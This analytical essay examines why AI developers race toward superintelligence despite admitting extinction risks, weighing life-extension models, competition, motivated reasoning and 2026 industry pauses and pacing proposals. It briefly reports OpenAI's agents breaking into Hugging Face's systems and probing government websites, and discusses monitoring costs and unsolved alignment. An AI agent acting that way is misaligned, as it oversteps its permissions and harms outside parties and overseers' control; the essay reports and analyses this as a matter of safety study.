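Bostrom's surgical analogy also leaves out consent, which surgeons need from their patients. In his 2026 reply, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent at all, and says that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before going ahead. He does not ask for unanimity, having already acknowledged that giving everyone a veto would block almost any large project.

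A defender of Bostrom could answer that nobody has consented to ageing either, and that a majority who voted to wait would impose an earlier death on some of the old and sick. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks waiting is harmless, but it doesn't entitle a company to make the choice for everyone.

Häggström also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He guesses that most would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and would think anyone who asked had gone mad. He cites no survey, and Bostrom points out that people's stated preferences may reflect different beliefs about the risks and benefits. But overriding those preferences on the basis of a calculation that people would gain is paternalism, and Häggström rejects paternalism that might kill everyone. He is 58, old enough to benefit from an early launch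 by Bostrom's calculation.

Häggström quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so his arithmetic treats a 20% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity. Most people would think it monstrous to kill a fifth of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and the gamble on extinction could leave nobody to carry on. One reply is that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead, even if the expected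 number of deaths is the same. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse.

A parent might also refuse the gamble for a child's sake. Bostrom replies that such concerns may roughly cancel out, because old people who love their grandchildren would wait longer and young people who love their grandparents would wait less. His reply covers only people alive now. Häggström also cares about later generations, and anyone who shares his concern has a reason for caution that the model omits.

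In Jones's model, whether giving future people more weight raises or lowers the acceptable risk depends on whether AI reduces mortality. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

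This depends on the questionable assumptions that mortality would never improve without AI and that a larger population is better in direct proportion to its size. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* relaxes the second assumption by making each addition to the population count for less, and in one version the acceptable risk falls from 30% to 8%. People who do not yet exist also lose little if superintelligence arrives 50 years later. Bostrom cites his own 2003 work, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile for future people if they make extinction less likely.

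Both models also assume that everyone shares the medical benefits. Suppose that everyone has 40 years left and that success adds 20 years for only one person in ten. Someone certain to benefit gains from launching if the risk is below 33%, but someone with a one-in-ten chance of benefiting gains only if the risk is below 5%. The head of an AI company could reasonably expect to be among the first to benefit, so a gamble that looked good to them could be bad for most of the people exposed to it. Both models also treat death as the worst outcome, although a cruel government that controlled a superintelligence might do something worse to people.

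The public's lack of consent is an ethical objection to launching, but a selfish developer could admit it and still want to launch. Affection for children or concern for humanity's future would change what the developer wanted, so the hope of a longer life would be less likely to make them hurry.

### Does life extension need superintelligence?

A person who mainly wants to live longer should care about any way of doing so, including ordinary medical research and AI systems built only for medicine. If either succeeded, the person would also have more to lose from a hasty launch of superintelligence. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that soon cuts age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence might then make sense, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

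His timing formula gives a similar result. If the yearly chance of death fell by 90%, a person facing a launch risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year should wait about 32 years instead of nine, by which time the risk would be below 2%. This supports the LessWrong author's suggestion that a cure for ageing would make developers more careful, at least if they were consciously acting on a wish to live longer. A much better life after superintelligence would shorten the wait, especially for people who discount the future.

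Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough without superintelligence is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. Jones's slides raise the possibility of focusing on narrower AI for medical research, which might provide some of the benefit with less of the danger. Neither Jones nor Bostrom estimates how likely these alternatives are to succeed, so their models cannot show how much longevity a person would give up by slowing the race to superintelligence.

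Spending on safety is another way for a selfish person to live longer. Jones calculates that if an American's life is worth $10 million, as economists commonly assume, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to that person, more than a year's economic output per head. In his simulations, which used extinction risks from zero to 2% and gave no weight to future generations, the best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged about 8% of national income. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was small or the spending would have achieved little. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

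### From a reason to a motive

A developer who wanted to live longer would have reason to seek AGI within a few decades, but also to spend heavily on safety and to pause before using the finished system. This developer would have little reason to care which company succeeded. The wish for a longer life alone doesn't explain why companies fight to release a model a few weeks before their competitors. They must also want to win or believe that a rival's system would be much more dangerous.

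The same arithmetic can appeal to people with different motives. Someone who thinks about the 170,000 people who die each day may want to hurry for the sake of strangers, with no particular interest in living to 1,400. Others may find the argument useful after they have decided to race. Häggström fears that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and feel encouraged to press ahead, although he believes Amodei is driven by glory and ambition. If that happened, the paper might speed up the race even though the fear of death had little to do with it.

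People don't reliably do what would lengthen their lives, and many smoke or skip medical tests. Jones and Bostrom show that a person who values a very long life could have good reason to accept a large risk from AI. They offer no evidence that anyone building AI has made this calculation, or would build it more slowly if the calculation favored delay.

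## Do developers misjudge the risk, or fail to feel it?

Jones and Bostrom both assume that people who put the risk of extinction at 10% use that figure when they decide what to do. If developers don't, explaining their behavior doesn't require a reward large enough to justify the risk, because they never weighed one against the other. They may have the number wrong, or they may have a reasonable number that has almost no effect on their daily work. They may also not believe the number at all and quote it for effect.

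### Are the warnings advertising?

If talk of extinction is a sales technique, there is no puzzle to explain, because nobody is racing towards something they think might kill them. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. A machine that could kill everyone sounds worth a huge investment. Marx (2026) likewise argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors. When staff at the leading companies issued their warnings in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public.

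Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, whatever its author intended. Jacobin does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. But if the warnings are sincere, the publicity only helps pay for the work, and it remains unclear why these people are building something they fear.

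The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the warnings are insincere. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion about the risks of superintelligence between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others, before Amodei worked in technology. Legg was also warning about superhuman machines before he co-founded DeepMind. Altman's case is less clear, because he published his warning only months before OpenAI's launch. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars by talking about the end of the world to funders who believed in it more sincerely than the executive did.

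Some people also gave up money to warn others. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still has shares in OpenAI, so a determined cynic could say that he was advertising its products too. It is harder to say that of Kokotajlo, who refused to keep quiet about OpenAI even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result.

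Researchers with no AI company to promote are also worried. Alexander cites the 2024 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, which covered 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or higher.

Many of the executives with the most to sell play down the risk. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects their statements. Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid, and Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, said he had never worried about the technology. Altman sounded more optimistic as OpenAI grew. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* notes that the list of concerns he gave Congress in 2023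 included privacy and cybersecurity but left out the existential threat he had described in 2015.

Amodei, by contrast, has said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks and that "we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also acknowledged that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to Olson's *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026). These statements seem unlikely to be a tactic to raise the price in the approaching share sale, as a cynic might suspect, because they tell investors that the company doesn't understand its product and should develop it more slowly.

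Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with another version of the charge, that companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will trust a few large firms with AI and ban everyone else.

### Getting used to a frightening number

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that many developers don't fully mean what they say, but they blame ordinary human failings rather than a marketing plan. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they see "a grain of truth" in the game-theory explanation that an engineer who expects disaster whatever they do may decide to enjoy the salary and respect in the meantime. But they think this explanation is overdone and give more weight to habit, optimism, beliefs that people profess without feeling, and the kind of person willing to start an AI company.

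Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people in the field have grown used to odds that would horrify any other engineer. Structural engineers, they say, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail over 50 years. A 10% chance of catastrophe from AI is 10,000 times higher, and it puts all of humanity at risk. Amodei has followed his estimate of 10 to 25% by pointing out that this leaves a 75 to 90% chance that "everything goes fine".

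The bridge comparison is a powerful criticism of the industry but weak evidence of what developers think and feel. Bridge engineers base their figures on measurements and long experience, whereas a p(doom) is mostly a hunch. Yudkowsky and Soares fairly reply that having only a hunch is itself alarming, but that doesn't show that developers have stopped noticing the danger. Governments would close a bridge that was likely to collapse and stop a rival from building a worse one. AI developers have no such assurance, and may quote a 10% p(doom) calmly because they think refusing to build would change little.

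A footnote in the same supplement gives a better example of habit. By the 1950s, anaesthesia was killing between 1 and 10 patients in 10,000, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut deaths a hundredfold. Hyman and Silver, whom the footnote quotes, suggest that the profession had grown used to a rate that looked good by the standards of medicine. Better equipment may also have helped, but the case makes it plausible that well-meaning experts can tolerate an avoidable danger for years, even without a large reward for doing so.

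To argue that developers are too optimistic, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses other engineers' specific objections, and puts the chance of running into difficulties at 20%, an estimate nobody should believe. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long or difficult one's own project will be. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers' estimates of the risk are frightening and still too low. But Hubinger has said openly that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so he at least isn't relying on a plan he wrongly thinks will work.

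### Which famous scientists fooled themselves?

Yudkowsky and Soares add a list of brilliant people who did reckless or foolish things, but only some of them deceived themselves. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and he may have known that it could. Thomas Edison tried to mislead other people when he paid an engineer to electrocute dogs and so discredit a competitor's wiring. The supplement says that mercury poisoned Isaac Newton during his alchemical research, but gives no sign that he had considered the danger and explained it away. Napoleon didn't pretend that war was safe, but he trusted his plan for invading Russia too much. He spent nearly two years preparing, and the plan could work only if the Russians fought a decisive battle before his 30 days of supplies ran out.

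Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol, is a better example. He insisted that the lead was safe and, according to the supplement, almost certainly poisoned himself with it. Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, kept recommending huge doses of vitamin C for cancer and heart disease despite evidence against it.

The statistician Ronald Fisher is a good example of an expert reaching a conclusion that suited him. He smoked, and he argued that the link between cigarettes and lung cancer might not be causal. He died of colon cancer, but smoking probably didn't cause it. According to the supplement, colon cancer is 39% more common in long-term smokers, which means smoking accounts for about 28% of their cases (0.39/1.39).

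Fisher, Midgley and Pauling all rejected the evidence that they were wrong. It is stranger that Amodei and Hubinger warn publicly about the danger and still continue their work. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that self-deception about safety can't be the full explanation.

### Understanding without feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who admit the danger may say one thing in public, tell themselves another in private and expect something else to happen. Their main example is Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world and the great companies that would come first. They find no grief or horror in it, and doubt that anyone who said it was picturing the deaths of their friends and their friends' children.

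One joke is weak evidence, since people also joke about things that terrify them. Altman's stock of gas masks and antibiotics shows that he can take a catastrophe seriously. His lack of similar preparations for AI may mean that he didn't feel the danger, or that he thought such supplies wouldn't help.

Bengio has given the best first-hand account of understanding the risk without feeling it. In 2019 he read a draft of a book by Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that Russell's reasoning made sense to him but hadn't sunk in emotionally or changed how he saw his own work. He kept feeling good about his research and "looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by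 the middle of 2023 he had come to think that the work he had built his identity around might be helping to cause a disaster.

By his account, he had also thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, which helps explain his earlier calm. ChatGPT led him to put it at 5 to 20 years. So he may have changed his mind because of new evidence about timing, with the feelings following later. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he gives more weight to emotion, saying that he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild. Whichever came first, he changed what he worked on and now leads research into safer kinds of AI. Failing to take the danger seriously was therefore one reason this researcher had kept doing his earlier work. The heads of the leading companies can't say they thought AGI was far off, because they have expected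 it within years for some time.

Other people may make the very calculation this explanation rules out. In a 2026 Davos conversation, published as Center for Humane Technology's *The Race to Build God*, Bengio said he had been told that some people in Silicon Valley would accept a 50% chance of destroying humanity for a 50% chance of living forever. He didn't say who had told him or how many such people there were.

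### Beliefs that suit the believer

Bengio explains his earlier attitude by saying that it is painful to think one's work might be destructive, so people brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory and weigh evidence in the ways most likely to produce it. But they can't believe whatever they like, because they also need a justification that seems reasonable to them.

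*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that motivated reasoning may influence AI developers, alongside profit and national security. The motive behind that reasoning could be money, power, or just the wish to see themselves as good people. The paper raises this as a possibility but doesn't test it. If Kunda is right, though, motivated reasoning should be common in thinking about AI, because nobody has data on superintelligence that could rule out a comforting argument.

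Motivated reasoning doesn't easily explain the developers' high risk estimates, because someone who wanted to keep a clear conscience would do better to believe in a risk of 0.1% than one of 25%. It fits the evidence better if the convenient belief is that the world will be safer with this particular developer in the race. On that reasoning, which Jacobin summarizes as "the risk is the justification", a high p(doom) is no obstacle and may even strengthen the case for taking part.

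Coxon, who saw something like this from the inside, told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares write that researchers now say China will build superintelligence if they don't, but that OpenAI's founders gave other reasons. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman named Google as the rival to beat. Developers have kept concluding that they should push ahead even as the rival they fear has changed, as one would expect if they reached the conclusion before they had the reason. But the competition did change over those years, so they may have been responding to events.

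Critics have interests too. *why smart people make weak arguments* argues that academics and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens have become too willing to accept bad arguments against it. A convenient belief deserves a more careful check, but it may still be true.

### The most optimistic person acts

The people who build AI could be unusually optimistic even if nobody's reasoning is biased. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which everyone wants what is best for all, and any one member can take a step that affects the rest. If each member follows their own judgement, somebody will take that step more often than is best.

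Suppose a project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and everyone who could start it agrees that only a risk below 10% is acceptable. Nobody knows the true figure. Each person's estimate is equally likely to be 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35%, so the estimates are correct on average. A person starts the project only if their estimate is 5%, and each person has a one in seven chance of arriving at that estimate.

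| Who decides | Chance that the project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One person | 14% |
| Any one of 5 people | 54% |
| Any one of 11 people | 82% |
| A majority of 11 people | 0.2% |

The second figure is 1 − (6/7)⁵, and the third replaces the 5 with 11. The people who went ahead made honest estimates, but they all put the risk at a quarter of its true level. A journalist who interviewed them, and never met the people whose estimates were higher, might accuse them of fooling themselves. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

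Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar selection effect when OpenAI was founded. In 2015, some people already thought that aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and "none of them founded OpenAI". Anyone who said then that the danger was unacceptable got puzzled looks and little sympathy.

The simple version of the curse predicts that builders will have unusually low estimates of the risk, but Amodei's 10 to 25% is well above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The curse can still apply, because people act on their view of the whole project, including how much good it will do and how well they would run it. A founder might be more pessimistic than average about the danger but exceptionally optimistic about the benefits and their own ability to run the project.

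The curse also depends on the group's average judgement being better than that of the person who acts. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes the idea that acting without society's consent is especially likely to do harm. People who ignore the majority are sometimes right, and a committee would have rejected many new ideas. That is a better argument for experiments that society can reverse than for one that could kill everyone.

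If developers seem deluded mainly because the field selects for optimists, changing one founder's mind will achieve little. The next most optimistic person can still go ahead, and will seem just as deluded.

### Do they simply disagree?

Calling developers biased assumes that they are wrong, but some may have considered the arguments and disagreed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried either. If they mean it, their part in the race isn't puzzling, and neither is Nadella's decision to fund much of OpenAI's. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI. But that would be as much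 a reason to doubt LeCun's confidence as to doubt Coxon's alarm.

Other developers accept that the risk is high but believe they are reducing it. Bengio said at Davos that many company leaders understand the problem, feel they have no choice but to compete, and think they can do more for safety from the top. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 22% if a careful company stays out of the race and 20% if it joins. Its chief executive can honestly quote the 20% figure, be horrified by it, and still keep working, because leaving would raise the risk to 22%. A 20% risk is unacceptable by the standard of the bridge comparison, but the chief executive's decision depends on the two-point difference.

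A careful newcomer might raise the risk instead of lowering it, by pushing the leader to hurry. Founders would also like to believe that their joining lowers the risk, and an interview wouldn't show whether they had judged this honestly or to suit themselves. Either judgement could be mistaken.

The two-lab example suggests what would change if developers took the danger more seriously. In that example, the directors value disaster at 0 and winning at 1. If both valued disaster below about −0.41, neither would gain by rushing while the other was careful, so mutual care would become stable. But mutual haste would also remain stable until that value fell below about −9.7, because a lab that slows down alone reduces the chance of disaster by only 1.5 percentage points. Developers who felt the danger more strongly would therefore find it much easier to stick to a pause if they trusted their rivals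 to do the same, but they would have to be extremely frightened to slow down alone.

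## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice slowed its own work, and the leading companies began to discuss limits that would apply to all of them. These events changed some conditions of the race but not others, so they can help show what drives it wherever the explanations predict different behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how a developer with only one of the motives should behave.

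| Main motive | Enforceable joint slowdown | Closest rival drops out | Pay conflicts with the mission | Age and health | Ageing becomes curable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Supports it | Slows down | Does whatever keeps the company ahead | No difference | No change |
| Money | Opposes it if it cuts profits | Continues while it pays | Takes the pay | No clear difference | No change |
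| Status or power | Supports it if it protects their position | Slows down once the lead is safe | Gives up pay for rank or control | Older people may hurry | Little change |
| Curiosity | Opposes it if research must stop | No change | Takes the more interesting work | No difference | No change |
| Longer life | Accepts a short one, opposes a very long one | Little change | Does whatever brings treatments sooner | Older and sicker people hurry most | Slows down |
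| Misjudgement | Sees little need for it until something frightening happens | No change | No clear prediction | No difference | No change |

The unconscious defence against death is missing because it fits haste and caution equally well.

Some of the other predictions are hard to tell apart. A leading company that wants to stay ahead may welcome a joint slowdown as much as one that only fears its rivals. The last two columns best distinguish the wish for a longer life from the other motives, but an older founder may also hurry to become famous while there is time. No breakthrough against ageing has happened yet, so the events of 2026 mostly test the first two columns.

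### Promises that depended on rivals

It would help if companies wrote down what they would do if they had no rivals. Two of them have come close.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar.

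Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. If one company paused alone, according to a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also gained an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", which remained in the July version.

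Both revisions support the competition explanation. OpenAI's is stronger evidence because its exception applies only if a rival acts first. But competition is also the most respectable reason a company can give for relaxing a promise, and no safety policy would mention a wish to be rich or famous, even if that were a motive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that blaming competitive pressure for Anthropic's change was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He also reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, which makes it harder to rely on any company's later promises.

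### OpenAI slows down alone

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

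This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company's policy required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might have reached it. Anthropic did not join the pause. Days earlier, it had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

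OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Its agents had been probing government websites (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). During the pause, OpenAI also held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

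These pauses count against the strongest version of the competition explanation, in which no company can slow down until its rivals do. They are much weaker evidence about long pauses, because a company that stops for two weeks can still hope to make up the time, but one that stops for a year might lose its place among the leaders. They also don't show how competitors respond to restraint. OpenAI's announcement described the August pause in the past tense, so its rivals probably heard about it too late to slow down at the same time.

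Even short pauses now give up more progress than they used to. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly the model predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the new rate, an 11-day halt in pretraining would give up as much progress on this measure as an 11-week halt would have at the old rate.

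The timing of the pauses also fits the idea that developers had failed to feel the danger. OpenAI had strong rivals both before and after July, but that month its own agents attacked another company. Altman called this the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). We would expect that reaction from someone who had known the estimated risk but had not felt it before.

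But OpenAI had other reasons to act. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, its policy called for a pause, and several of its safety leaders had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, competition for staff pushed OpenAI towards caution. The pauses provide almost no evidence about the wish for a longer life as a motive, because a healthy middle-aged person has little to lose by waiting two weeks.

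### Asking for a limit that binds everyone

OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the whole industry for more restraint than either has shown alone. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, Amodei signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The Decoder points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow development rather than for an immediate pause.

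The calls became more urgent in September. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it may have seemed to have less to lose than usual from a slowdown.

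On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for an exemption from competition law, according to Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026). The request is better evidence that he is serious than the call itself. Companies that agree to hold back their products can be prosecuted for collusion, so anyone who seriously wanted a joint pause would have to deal with that problem.

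Others wanted the companies to act without waiting for new laws. A statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September urged them to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The Trump administration was unwilling to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss and suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. Then, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies could pass these limits only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of humanity's future, but they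 also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also objected that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable and encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. Such a limit would also be easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very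 capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so might stay within the limit. They still thought the proposal would do some good, though less than the alternatives.

Kaplan had also defended Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments. The competition explanation predicts that developers will refuse to stop alone but offer to stop together. This position fits a hurry to escape death less well, since limits tied to progress in safety could last for decades. But a developer who wanted a longer life might support such limits to survive long enough to enjoy it.

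### Does the proposal cost anything?

A company can propose a limit and take credit for it while expecting that nobody will agree to it. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was a leading donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic's record is also mixed. It drafted a federal bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure it was better than no bill.

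Publishing the loss figures was a bigger sacrifice for the companies than making proposals. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic disclosed similar data within two weeks. This is a small example of companies doing together what neither had done alone, although they give up much less by sharing a chart than by stopping a training run.

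The kind of limit a company supports would reveal more about its motives. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, so a leader who mainly wanted to stay in front should prefer a limit on the speed of progress, which preserves the gaps between companies. Altman and Brockman proposed a ceiling, which would count against the status explanation if OpenAI is ahead and the ceiling is low. But they haven't named a number, so nobody can tell which company it would stop first.

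### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule shows how much such a proposal should change a person's mind. The updated probability of each explanation is its initial probability times the chance that it would have produced the proposal, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations. The numbers here are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that exactly one of three explanations is the main driver.

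| Main driver | Initial probability | Chance of such a proposal | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Status | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Mortality | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.45, and 0.30/0.45 is 0.67. The proposal makes the competition explanation more likely and cuts the probability of the mortality hypothesis by half or slightly more, but it doesn't rule out any explanation.

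The result changes if the proposal is insincere. If a company would make it for good publicity whatever its real motive, the proposal is equally likely under all three explanations, and the probabilities return to 0.50 for competition, 0.25 for status and 0.25 for mortality. If the proposal is a tactic for protecting a lead, it might be more likely under status than under competition. With chances of 0.4 under competition, 0.6 under status and 0.2 under mortality, the probability of competition stays at its starting value of 0.50, while status rises to 0.38 and mortality falls to 0.13.

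Similar statements also shouldn't each count as new evidence, because if one was insincere, the others may have been too. Altman's remarks in September, the November proposal and Kaplan's reply came from two companies that were answering each other, and both were preparing to sell shares. Applying the original chances three times, as if the statements were independent, would wrongly raise the probability of the competition explanation to 0.86 and cut that of the mortality explanation to 0.02.

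### Would curing ageing first slow the race?

Curing ageing first, as the LessWrong author suggested, would test the mortality hypothesis and might also slow the race. In Bostrom's timing model, developers who consciously want to live longer would then have reason to wait decades.

A cure would have a weaker effect on a race between companies. In the two-lab example, lengthening the lives of everyone who avoids disaster has the same effect as increasing the fear of disaster. A cure could therefore help companies keep an agreement long before it was enough to make any of them slow down alone.

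If ageing were cured, investors would also have longer lives to lose, but each controls only a small part of the race, and many manage other people's money and have to show a return within years. Suppliers of computing would still expect payment. A government that feared Chinese dominance would still fear it, perhaps more so if a hostile ruler could stay in power for centuries. So if only the founders are racing to avoid death, much of the pressure on them would remain.

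The test would also be hard to interpret. Some people want to hurry in order to save others, and a cure would give them less reason to hurry too, so a slowdown would show that avoiding death mattered, but not that developers feared their own. If AI had produced the cure, that success might even increase enthusiasm for more powerful AI.

The result is also unlikely to arrive in time, because treatments for ageing take a long time to test and the companies expect AGI within years. Asking developers what they would do after a breakthrough in treating ageing would be quicker, but useful only if they answered honestly.

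### Studies that researchers could run

Researchers could survey staff at AI laboratories about their age, health, shareholding, interest in life extension and estimate of the extinction risk. They could also ask how many years each person would wait if waiting cut that risk from 10% to 5%. If the wish for a longer life matters, older people and those keenest on life extension should accept shorter waits than colleagues with similar jobs, wealth and risk estimates. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200 people, and one of 0.1 about 780. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so a large enough sample is conceivable, though it would need to include people who didn't sign.

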